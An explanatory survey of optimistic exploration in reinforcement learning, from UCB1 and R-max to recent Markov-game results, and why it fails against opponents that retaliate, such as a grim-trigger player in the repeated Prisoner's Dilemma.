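# Optimistic exploration against opponents that retaliate

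## How optimistic exploration works, and what changes when the other party retaliates

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a principle for agents that learn by acting. An agent that follows it acts as if each poorly known action were as good as the evidence still allows, and so it tries the actions it knows least about. Many algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, rest on this principle. Its best-known guarantees concern settings where a bad choice costs one bad result, after which the agent can choose differently. (Game theorists also speak of "optimistic" gradient methods, which extrapolate from recent gradients to steady the learning process; that is a different idea and involves no preference for untried actions.)

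Suppose a purchasing program orders parts from the same supplier every week, and both sides keep their word. The program has never paid late, so it has no data on what would happen if it did. Standard optimistic exploration rules will make it try, usually early. This does little harm if the supplier responds by insisting on cash for a week, but a great deal if the supplier never extends credit again. The program can't tell from its own records which kind of supplier it has.

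### The two-armed bandit

The standard model of exploration is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines (the "arms"), each with an unknown average payout, and chooses one to play in each round. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to medicine, where William Thompson asked in 1933 which of several treatments a doctor should give to the next patient. Website owners now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, and network engineers use them to choose routes.

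A gambler is choosing between two slot machines. Machine A has paid 0.6 per play on average over fifty plays, and machine B has been played once and paid nothing. Exploiting means continuing to play A. Exploring means playing B again, which probably pays less now but may show that B is the better machine. If B actually pays 0.8 on average and the first play was bad luck, a gambler who only exploits will earn 0.2 less per play on average than B would pay, and will never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. A gambler who keeps playing both machines equally will make half of all plays on the worse machine, even long after the results show which one it is.

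Researchers measure a strategy by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than always playing the best arm would. If arm *i*'s average reward is Δᵢ lower than the best arm's, the expected regret is the sum over all arms of Δᵢ times the expected number of plays of arm *i*. The learner therefore keeps regret low by limiting how often it plays inferior arms.

Optimism does this with a simple recipe, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state in general form. The learner lists all the environments that are plausible given its data, picks the most favourable one on the list, and does whatever would be best there. In a bandit problem the most favourable plausible environment is the one where each arm's true average sits at the top of its confidence interval, so the learner computes that upper limit for each arm and plays the arm with the highest one. The result is an upper confidence bound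 (UCB) algorithm. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. With rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the highest index

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from arm *i* so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and *t* is the total number of plays so far.

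For example, suppose A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B always gives 0.2, but the learner does not know that the rewards are constant.

| Plays so far (*t*) | Plays of A | Plays of B | Index of A | Index of B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.38 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.68 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.38 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.47 | A |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | A |
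| 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.48 | 1.60 | B |

The learner chooses B on plays 4, 8, 11 and 15, even though B's reward has never been more than a third of A's. While the learner isn't choosing B, $n_B$ stays fixed and ln *t* keeps growing, so B's margin widens until its index overtakes A's. Another low-reward play of B then narrows the margin again.

The width of the margin comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded rewards is likely to stray from the true mean. For an arm with *s* plays, the chance that its average lies below its true mean by at least *c* is at most $e^{-2sc^2}$. Substituting $c = \sqrt{2 \ln t / s}$ gives $t^{-4}$, which shrinks very fast. So with high probability each index really is an overestimate, and this drives the proof. An inferior arm can win the comparison only if the best arm's average has fallen unusually low, or the inferior arm's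 average has risen unusually high, or the learner has played the inferior arm too seldom to separate the two. The first two events are rare. The last becomes impossible after about $8 \ln n / \Delta_i^2$ plays of that arm, where *n* is the length of the whole run. Auer and colleagues conclude that the expected number of plays of an inferior arm is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta_i^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

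In the example, Δ is 0.4, so the bound allows about 465 plays of B over 10,000 plays. The actual number is closer to 94 because the payouts contain no noise.

UCB1 never stops playing inferior arms, though it plays them less and less often. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any strategy with low regret across all problems of this kind must play each inferior arm a number of times that grows at least logarithmically. The resulting loss is small with slot machines, but with a supplier it means continuing to pay late, at lengthening intervals, for as long as the relationship lasts.

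Exploration without optimism has the same feature. The simplest alternative, ε-greedy, usually plays the action that looks best, but with some small probability ε it plays one at random. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it picks the worse-looking action in 5% of rounds, so it is more likely than not to try that action within fourteen rounds. Auer and colleagues compared a version of ε-greedy in which ε shrinks over time with tuned relatives of UCB1 on seven sets of machines, over 100,000 plays averaged across 100 runs. Well-tuned ε-greedy almost always did best, but its performance dropped quickly when its parameters did not suit the problem. The case for optimism was that it needs little tuning and directs its trials at actions that might still turn out to be best, which include a provocative action with no record.

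### Bonuses and optimistic starting values

A bandit learner faces the same choice every round. In most tasks, though, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past.

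Optimism carries over to MDPs as an exploration bonus, an extra reward for rarely tried actions. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse an algorithm that adds

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

to the estimated reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, where *N(s,a)* counts how often the agent has done so and β is a constant that sets the strength of the bonus. The agent then plans as usual with these inflated rewards. Since planning looks ahead, the bonus draws the agent through familiar states towards unfamiliar ones, which a bandit index cannot do.

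The formula breaks down when the count is zero, so untried actions need optimistic initialization, which starts every estimate at or near the highest value possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no course of action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so Strehl and Littman assign exactly that value to every untried action. With γ at 0.95, it is 20. Suppose an agent stays in one state, has taken a familiar action 100 times for a reward of 0.6 each time, and uses β = 0.5. With its bonus, the familiar action counts as 0.65 per step, or 13 in total. The untried action counts as 20, so the agent takes it. If it gives a reward of 0.2 each time, it counts as 0.7 per step after the first try, which is still higher than 0.65, so the agent takes it again. After the second try it counts as about 0.55, and the agent returns to the familiar action permanently, because this bonus, unlike the margin in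 UCB1, does not grow while an action goes unused.

Optimistic initialization also works without any bonus. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will still explore if untried actions start with the highest values. The drawback is that learning is slow, because high starting values keep each other high. A state's value drops only once all its actions have low values, and an action that leads to a high-valued state gets a high value itself. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* cautions that such estimates can remain wrong for a long time with no real evidence behind them.

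Counting visits doesn't work well when an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, as with camera images. Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common substitutes, often called curiosity. One gives the agent extra reward wherever its own model predicts the next state badly. Another trains a neural network on the states seen so far to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, and bases the extra reward on the imitation error, which is largest on unfamiliar inputs. These methods lack the theoretical guarantees of the count-based bonus, but they also encourage the agent to seek out unfamiliar states.

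### Why optimism corrects itself, and when it cannot

The argument for optimism is that an agent can correct an overestimate by acting on it, but never discovers an underestimate because it avoids actions it undervalues. When an agent takes an action it rates highly, either the action is as good as hoped and the agent gains something, or the result lowers its estimate.

The clearest version of the argument is a theorem in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). The agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the real one. It picks the environment in which it could earn the highest reward and follows the best plan for it. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes every environment inconsistent with its history and picks again. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the finite list, so the contradictions eventually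 stop, and from some point on the agent earns the maximum reward. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the agent can lose before then.

This reasoning rests on two assumptions. The first is that trying an action doesn't change its payoffs. Auer and colleagues observe that UCB1 does not strictly need independent rewards, as long as an arm's expected reward, given its past rewards, stays the same. A resentful supplier breaks this condition indirectly, because after a late payment, paying on time no longer brings what it used to. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, as quoted in Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002), called optimistic initial values a "simple trick that can be quite effective on stationary problems". The qualification matters here because stationary problems are those whose payoffs don't shift over time.

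The other assumption is that the agent can come back from any state its experiments lead to. Researchers call this ergodicity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other by some course of action. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe it informally as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. The crash is a trap, a set of poor states that the agent cannot leave. Computer programs that play Go have had great success using a tree-based relative of UCB1 to choose which continuations to examine. Those continuations are simulated, so the program, unlike the helicopter, can try a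 disastrous move, note the result and start again from the position on the board.

The usual guarantees depend on this more than is obvious. Strehl and Littman define an efficient learner as one that acts nearly optimally in all but a limited number of steps, where "nearly optimally" means compared with the best policy *from the state the agent is then in*. An agent in a trap where every action is equally bad therefore meets the standard whatever it does. Strehl and Littman justify their definition with an example in which the very first action leads irrevocably to a region of either large or small rewards. A learner without prior knowledge couldn't tell which action to take, so they consider it unfair to penalize one for guessing wrong. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't protect an agent's owner from the loss when the agent guesses wrong.

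### A repeated game with two ways of retaliating

A second decision-maker turns the MDP into a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Both players choose an action in each state, and the two choices together determine the rewards and the next state. An MDP is the special case in which the other player has only one action in each state, and a repeated game is the special case with a single state. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-max, an optimistic algorithm, learns to do nearly as well as possible against any opponent in fixed-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A relationship with a supplier is not fixed-sum, because both parties can gain and both can lose.

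The usual simple model of such a relationship is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs used here are below, with the learner's first in each pair.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Learner defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff in the next round counts for 95% of the same payoff now. Endless mutual cooperation is therefore worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 to each player, and endless mutual defection is worth 20.

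Two well-known strategies retaliate in different ways. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Both cooperate as long as the learner does, so the learner cannot tell them apart without defecting.

Against either strategy, the learner faces an MDP with two states, "trusted" and "provoked". In the trusted state, cooperating yields 3 and keeps the learner there, while defecting yields 5 and moves it to the provoked state. In the provoked state, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. The two opponents differ in a single transition. One round of cooperation in the provoked state restores trust with tit-for-tat, so the process is ergodic, but nothing restores it with grim trigger, so the provoked state is a trap in which the learner loses more than half of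 the discounted payoff it could have had.

UCB1, as Cesa-Bianchi describes it in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, starts by playing each machine once, so it defects by the second round at the latest. An agent with optimistic initialization reasons, in effect, that an untried move might yield 5 in every round forever, which would be worth 100, while cooperation is worth 60. It therefore defects too, however long cooperation has lasted. Optimism applies only to environments that are still plausible, so an agent won't defect if its evidence already rules out the good outcome. If the learner knows from other sources that this supplier never forgives, it has no reason to be optimistic about paying late.

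The feedback that follows misleads UCB1. When UCB1 plays against grim trigger, with payoffs divided by 5 to bring them between 0 and 1, it cooperates in round one and receives 0.6. It defects in round two and receives 1.0, the highest possible reward, because the other player has not yet had a chance to respond. From round three on, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 0.2. After six rounds, the average is 0.47 for defecting and 0.2 for cooperating. The punishment has lowered both averages, but defecting still has the higher one, even though it triggered the punishment. In the long run UCB1 settles into defecting for 0.2 a round, which is the right choice given the data it has.

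An agent that keeps track of the state is better at identifying which action caused a bad outcome. It correctly learns that defecting in the trusted state leads to the provoked state, which was the purpose of the experiment. It can use this knowledge against tit-for-tat the next time it is in the trusted state, but not against grim trigger, because the agent will never return to that state.

### Three meanings of "adversary"

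The literature on learning against opponents calls nearly all of them adversaries, and the word covers cases that differ greatly in what exploration costs.

The mildest kind of adversary fixes all rewards before play begins. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) drop all statistical assumptions and suppose that each arm starts with an arbitrary sequence of rewards, one for every round. Such an adversary is called oblivious, and it cannot retaliate because the rewards do not depend on what the learner does. Their algorithm, Exp3, chooses arms at random, favouring those with high estimated returns and keeping a minimum probability for each. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, its expected shortfall against the best single arm is at most about 310, whatever the sequences. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that an adversary can simulate a deterministic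 player in advance and prepare a bad sequence to match. UCB1 is deterministic, so anyone who knows the rule and sees the rewards can work out when the next probe is due. Randomizing prevents this prediction but does not stop the probes. With two arms, for example, Exp3 chooses each with probability one half in the first round.

An adaptive adversary responds to the learner's earlier moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss in each round depend on the learner's entire history of actions. They call the adversary *m*-memory-bounded if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous *m*. Tit-for-tat has a memory of one, while grim trigger has unbounded memory because a single defection in the first round still affects the payoff in the thousandth. Against such adversaries, ordinary regret loses much of its meaning,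 since it compares the learner with someone who played differently but met the same responses, even though playing differently could have changed those responses.

An adaptive adversary in this sense is a function from histories to losses, and it doesn't need goals. A penalty for switching between machines fits the definition as well as a vengeful rival does. In the remaining sense, the adversary is a strategic agent, which chooses its responses to serve its own goals. (Usage varies, and Arora and colleagues describe every type of adversary as strategic.) Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi come close to this case with their example of a rigged casino, whose owner may set the payouts maliciously but has no interest in setting them all to zero, because then no gamblers would come. A supplier is in a similar position. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player who punishes forever against a learner that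 defects in return gets 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get if cooperation resumed, which gives it a reason to forgive. But a reputation for never forgiving is also valuable, because it may keep other customers from experimenting at all.

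## The view that optimism works even against an adversary

Retaliation hurts most when the other party has been cooperating and can stop. In a fixed-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a competent opponent already plays as harshly as it can, and an exploratory move can't make it play any harsher. The case for optimism is strongest in these games, where a learner that starts out knowing none of the payoffs can earn about as much as it could have guaranteed by knowing the game from the start, however its opponent plays.

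### R-max: do well or learn

The classic proof comes from Brafman and Tennenholtz, whose R-max agent plays a Markov game with *N* states and *k* actions for each player. An "entry" is a combination of a state, an action by the agent and an action by the opponent, so there are *Nk*² entries. The agent observes its current state and, after each round, the opponent's action and its own reward. It knows the highest possible reward, *R*max, but no other payoffs and no transition probabilities.

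R-max begins with a complete but highly optimistic model of the game, in which every entry pays the agent *R*max and leads to a fictitious extra state where every action pays *R*max forever. The agent labels all real entries "unknown". It then computes and follows the policy that guarantees the highest average reward over the next *T* steps of the model, whatever the opponent does. As it plays, it records the rewards it gets and the states it reaches. Once it has visited an entry often enough, it relabels the entry "known", replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again. As with optimistic initialization in general, the agent explores without explicitly choosing to do so.

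In one simple game, both players pick heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. An agent that knew the payoffs would pick at random and earn 0.5 on average. R-max starts by assuming that it will earn 1 whatever the two players pick. If both players pick heads in the first round, the agent earns 0 and learns that heads can fail. It still assumes that tails always earns 1, so it switches to tails. If the opponent stays with heads, the agent earns 1 in every round, twice what it could have guaranteed. The opponent can stop this only by picking tails, and the agent then learns that tails can fail too. From then on it randomizes evenly and earns 0.5 on average, having earned 0 in the two rounds that taught it the payoffs.

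Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this happens in general. Let *p* be the chance that the agent plays some unknown entry in the next *T* steps, and let *V*\* be the best average reward it could guarantee if it knew the game. The optimistic model never understates a reward, so the policy's value in the model is at least *V*\*. The model and the real game differ only along paths that touch an unknown entry, and along any such path the average reward differs by at most *R*max. Hence

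$$V_{\text{real}} \;\geq\; V_{\text{model}} - p\,R_{\max} \;\geq\; V^* - p\,R_{\max}.$$

If *p* is small, the agent is already earning nearly *V*\*. If *p* is large, it will probably learn something soon. The opponent's behaviour determines which happens, but it can't prevent both. There are only *Nk*² entries to learn, so the number of learning phases is limited.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the mixing time, the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward settles to within ε of its long-run value. If the best policy mixes in *T* steps, R-max has a chance of at least 1 − δ of coming within 2ε of that policy's guaranteed average. The number of steps it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the mixing time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/δ and 1/ε. In a fixed-sum game, the target is the maximin value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever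 the opponent does. The opponent may play any strategy, including one that keeps the agent from ever seeing parts of the game.

A polynomial number can still be very large. With two states, a mixing time of 10, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the paper requires more than 500 million visits to an entry before the agent can mark it as known. Brafman and Tennenholtz admitted that they had little intuition about how R-max would perform in practice.

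Two choices in the set-up matter for retaliation. First, the theorem concerns average reward, so any early loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that this fails when future rewards are discounted, because later gains then can't make up for early losses. Second, they define a policy's value as what it guarantees from the *worst* starting state. In a game with a trap, the benchmark is therefore only what an agent can earn inside the trap, and an agent that enters it on the first move still satisfies the theorem. Like Strehl and Littman, they don't expect an uninformed learner to guess right the first time. But they also acknowledge that this limits their results, and call them "primarily interesting" for irreducible games, which are ergodic whatever fixed strategies the two players adopt.

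### Optimism in self-play

Programs that learn Go or StarCraft mostly train by self-play, with one learning procedure controlling both sides. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the upper confidence bound to this setting. Their games are zero-sum and run in episodes of *H* steps. For every state and pair of actions, the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of what the maximizing player will earn from there on. The maximizing player acts on the upper estimates and the minimizing player on the lower ones, so each is optimistic about its own prospects. Each player's best action depends on the other's choice, so the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. It does this for a game in which each player's payoffs are its own optimistic estimates.

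With *S* states and *A* and *B* actions for the two players, the algorithm finds strategies within ε of equilibrium after a number of steps that grows as

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A B}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error quadruples the training, and doubling the length of the game multiplies it by sixteen. A later algorithm that learns values directly, without modelling the game, needs on the order of *H*⁵*SAB*/ε² steps, which is better when there are many states. Bai and Jin's regret bound, which grows with the square root of the number of steps played, measures the learner in each episode against an opponent that plays the best response to its current strategy. They point out that this is a stronger kind of guarantee than R-max's. The price is computation, since nobody knows a fast general method for finding the equilibria that the algorithm needs. In games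 where the players take turns, the difficulty disappears.

Self-play also removes most of the danger from exploration. In *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, Martin and Sandholm (2020) describe the rewards during such a learning phase as "fictional", because only the final strategy counts. Of the exploration rules they compared, a Bayesian version of UCB and Thompson sampling did consistently best. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one game at random from those it considers possible, in proportion to their probability, and plays as if it were the real one.

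### Opponents the learner does not control

A supplier or a rival bidder won't submit to being trained. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, gave an upper-confidence successor to R-max, called UCSG, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against an arbitrary opponent in a zero-sum game without episodes. According to *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021), the bound for general games of this kind is on the order of

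$$\sqrt[3]{D S^2 A T^2},$$

where *T* is now the number of rounds and *D* is the game's diameter. The diameter limits how long the learner may need to get from one state to another when the opponent sticks to some fixed strategy. If the opponent can make a state permanently unreachable, *D* is infinite and the bound says nothing.

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, studied the simpler case of a zero-sum game with a single state, where the learner has *k* actions, the opponent has *m*, and payoffs are noisy. Their version of UCB keeps an upper bound for every *pair* of actions:

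$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \bar{A}_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2T^2mk)}{\max(1,\, n_{ij})}},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average payoff observed when the opponent plays *i* and the learner plays *j*, and $n_{ij}$ counts how often that has happened. The learner then plays the mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities for its actions, that would guarantee the most if these inflated payoffs were real. The proof follows the same line as R-max's. If the learner earns less than the inflated game promises, the players must have landed on pairs whose payoffs it overstated, and each such round shrinks the overstatement. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the total shortfall against the value of the game is at most

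$$1 + 2\sqrt{mkT\ln(2mkT^2)}.$$

For a game with three actions on each side, the bound on average loss per round is 0.78 over 1,000 rounds and just under 0.10 over 100,000. It holds even if the opponent knows all the payoffs, sees the learner's mixed strategy before each round and picks the most damaging reply.

Thompson sampling has no such protection. O'Donoghue and colleagues construct a game in which the learner has a safe action and a risky one, and is unsure about one payoff. An informed opponent never makes the move that would reveal this payoff. The learner samples the unfavourable value in half the rounds, and in those rounds it randomizes evenly between its two actions. It therefore takes the risky action in a quarter of all rounds, losing 1 each time and learning nothing. An agent that always assumes the favourable value takes the safe action in every round and loses nothing.

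Their experiments also include ordinary UCB, which ignores the opponent and treats its own actions as slot machines. They generated random games with ten actions for the learner and five for the other side, and ran each algorithm for 1,000 rounds, averaging over 100 runs. In one condition the other side followed a fixed strategy that changed at random every 50 rounds. In the other it knew the game and always chose the best response. (K-learning is a Bayesian relative of UCB, and Exp3 is the randomized algorithm from Auer and colleagues.)

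| Algorithm | Mean reward, changing conditions | Mean reward, best-responding opponent |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, own actions only | 1.27 | −1.71 |
| UCB, pairs of actions | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| K-learning | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Exp3 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling, pairs of actions | 0.79 | 0.03 |

Ordinary UCB earned the most when the opponent had no aims of its own, and it lost every round against the best-responding opponent. So the claim that optimism works against adversaries holds for learners that model the adversary, but not for an algorithm like UCB1 that was designed for slot machines and then used in a market.

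All this assumes that the learner can see what the opponent did, which it often can't, for example when several radio transmitters choose channels at the same moment. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that in such "uninformed" Markov games, any learner's external regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Researchers therefore turned to weaker benchmarks. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced one that resembles the maximin value but considers only strategies the opponent has used, so a learner facing a mild opponent has to do better than the worst case. Over *K* episodes, its algorithm had regret on the order of √*K* against an opponent whose strategy never changes, and *K*^(2/3) at worst.

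In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (November 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues reduced the worst-case regret to √*K* as well, against an opponent who may know the algorithm and adapt from one episode to the next. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. They also explain why earlier methods fell short. Suppose the learner loses nothing in a state for 900 rounds, and then the opponent changes its behaviour so that the learner loses 1 per round for 100 rounds. The running average of the loss rises only to 0.1 by the end. Over those last 100 rounds the averages add up to about 5, while the learner actually loses 100. The learner relies on these averages to make decisions earlier in the episode.

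This is the strongest recent guarantee against an uncontrolled opponent, but it does not come from a UCB algorithm. Liu and colleagues keep a huge collection of candidate predictions about future losses and gradually shift weight towards those that prove accurate. They show that the purely optimistic choice, trusting whichever candidate predicts the smallest loss in each state, would remove one source of error but make the estimates too noisy, because it would rely on candidates with little evidence behind them. Their algorithm balances that error against the noise. It is far too slow to use. With 5 steps per episode, 2,000 episodes and 10 states, the limit they give on the number of candidates is about 10⁴⁰.

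None of the episodic results needs a condition like irreducibility. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves a regret guarantee for a form of Thompson sampling and emphasizes that it needs no assumption about diameter or ergodicity. Episodes make such conditions unnecessary because a bad state lasts only until the next restart. But a restart doesn't erase the opponent's memory, so an opponent that remembers earlier episodes can still retaliate for them.

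### Imagining that both sides will win

Loftin and colleagues object that optimism can badly misread a rival. When one algorithm controls both players and each is optimistic, both may expect to profit from the same untried outcome. In a zero-sum game that is impossible. They illustrate it with a zero-sum variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
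| **Row player cooperates** | *x*, −*x* | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row player defects** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the learner has seen every outcome except joint cooperation, so it doesn't know *x*. Bai and Jin's algorithm fills in a payoff of 1 for *both* players, which makes cooperation look attractive to both, so the algorithm may well try joint cooperation next. But learning *x* doesn't help, because both players will defect whatever its value. The row player would cooperate only if *x* were at least 0.5, and the column player would then be losing at least 0.5 and would rather defect.

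The waste can be large. In the "decoy task game", the maximizing player first chooses one of many difficult tasks. In one task, the target, it can win by working out the solution. In the others, the decoys, the opponent can immediately end the game in a tie, and a sensible opponent always will if it would otherwise lose. Solving a decoy is therefore worthless, but an optimistic self-play learner works on the decoys because, until it has solved one, it assumes that the opponent would also gain from letting the attempt go ahead.

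Loftin and colleagues call exploration strategically efficient if each side explores only with strategies that could belong to an equilibrium of some game consistent with the data. In their algorithm, Strategic ULCB, the maximizing player still uses the upper estimates, but it picks the strategy that guarantees the most against a hostile opponent. The minimizing player does the same with the lower estimates. The algorithm also keeps a separate, cautious pair of strategies to return at the end of training. Its regret bound has the same order as Bai and Jin's. Loftin and colleagues prove strategic efficiency only for games with deterministic transitions, and expect it to hold approximately in other games.

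Loftin and colleagues tested this with 10, 30 and 50 decoys. Each task was a 20-by-20 grid in which the player had to move right 19 times in a row, which a player choosing left or right at random would manage about once in 524,000 attempts. The optimistic algorithms needed more training roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. The strategic versions hardly slowed down, and with 50 decoys they still needed much less training than the optimistic ones did with 10. The game was designed to expose the fault, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary games. A more neutral test used randomly generated games, five or six moves deep, with no built-in decoys. The strategic versions again learned faster, and one of them had a large lead in the deeper games.

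A defender of optimism can accept all of this, because the objection concerns wasted training time in self-play and the remedy is itself optimistic. Strategic ULCB is still optimistic about unobserved payoffs and drops only the optimism about the opponent. R-max already worked this way. It assigns each unknown entry a payoff of *R*max for the agent and zero for the opponent, and plans against the opponent's most harmful reply.

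### A learner whose next move anyone can compute

An opponent that can predict UCB1's moves may also be able to steer them, because in a game the opponent helps determine the rewards UCB1 uses to choose its moves. Earlier research on outside attackers who tamper with a bandit learner's rewards found that small changes can be enough to make the learner favour an arm the attacker chooses. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, show that tampering may not be necessary, because a player can get a similar effect through ordinary moves.

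Kocabay and colleagues study a "leader" who knows both sides' payoffs and can see the learner's counts and averages. The leader picks one of the learner's actions and at first plays so that it gives the learner a high payoff. It then switches to a strategy that benefits itself, under which that action is no longer the learner's best. The learner keeps choosing the action because its average is still high. If an action has yielded 1 for 1,000 rounds and then yields 0.3, its average stays above 0.6 for another 1,333 rounds. The paper compares the leader's payoff with the Stackelberg value, which is what it could get by announcing a strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. It proves that deception yields more if the gain per round, multiplied by the number of rounds the learner keeps choosing the action, exceeds the leader's loss in the first phase.

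That condition is hard to meet. The proof requires the learner to stay with the chosen action without interruption, but UCB1's margin for an action grows while that action goes unplayed, which eventually leads the learner to try it again. Even if the chosen action has paid 1 every time and the alternative paid 0 on its only trial, standard UCB1 returns to the alternative on the seventh play. The simulation results are mixed. Over 20,000 rounds, the leader's average gain from deception was slightly positive in games modelled on security patrols and negative in random games. In an instance built to satisfy the theorem, with 200,000 rounds and only five runs, the leader gained about 55,000 in total. When the learner tested for sudden changes in its rewards, it escaped after three rounds and the leader lost about 500.

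Other simple learners have the same weakness. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that always plays whatever would have done best against its opponent's past moves. They describe a game in which the opponent can't average more than zero by announcing a strategy, but can win 1 every second round, indefinitely, by alternating between two moves. The learner is vulnerable because it treats its opponent's past behaviour as a forecast. Optimism can't be the cause, since this learner doesn't explore at all. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding even a roughly optimal deception against this learner is computationally intractable in general, though an opponent doesn't need the best deception to profit from one.

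The usual way to avoid being predictable is to randomize, as Exp3 does. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that Exp3's bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, and that it can exploit weak opponents. Against someone who plays scissors 60% of the time, it drifts towards always playing rock, which leaves it exposed if the opponent switches to paper. Against a best-responding opponent, Exp3 earned less than UCB applied to pairs of actions, because it doesn't use the game's structure and is slow to drop bad moves.

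Randomizing doesn't end manipulation either, because an opponent may still be able to shift the learner's odds. In Kocabay and colleagues' constructed instance, Exp3 soon stopped favouring the chosen action, but the leader still gained about 83,000 on average, more than it did against UCB, though the results varied widely between runs. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some games an opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value from any learner that rarely plays actions with poor past totals. Randomness can also be combined with optimism. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) proposes a randomized form of optimism and sets it against UCB and a variant of Exp3.

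In zero-sum games, UCB over pairs of actions does better. It computes its strategy deterministically, but that strategy is usually mixed, and the guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the mixture. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) describes a game with two actions on each side in which such an opponent can still force the algorithm's regret up to the order of √(*T* log *T*), while other algorithms keep it to (log *T*)². Even so, UCB's average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

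### What a guaranteed minimum leaves out

The supplier from the previous section is not playing a zero-sum game, and *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) observes that most opponents in practice aren't either. They try to raise their own payoff, which only sometimes means lowering the learner's. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the opponent still applies, but it ensures only the payoff the learner could get against an opponent trying to minimize it.

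Brafman and Tennenholtz state that R-max also secures the maximin value in general-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the maximin value is 1, because a player who always defects can't get less. Irreducibility doesn't help here, because a repeated game has only one state and is therefore automatically irreducible. A grim trigger opponent defects forever after one defection, but that rule is part of the opponent's strategy, and the model doesn't represent it.

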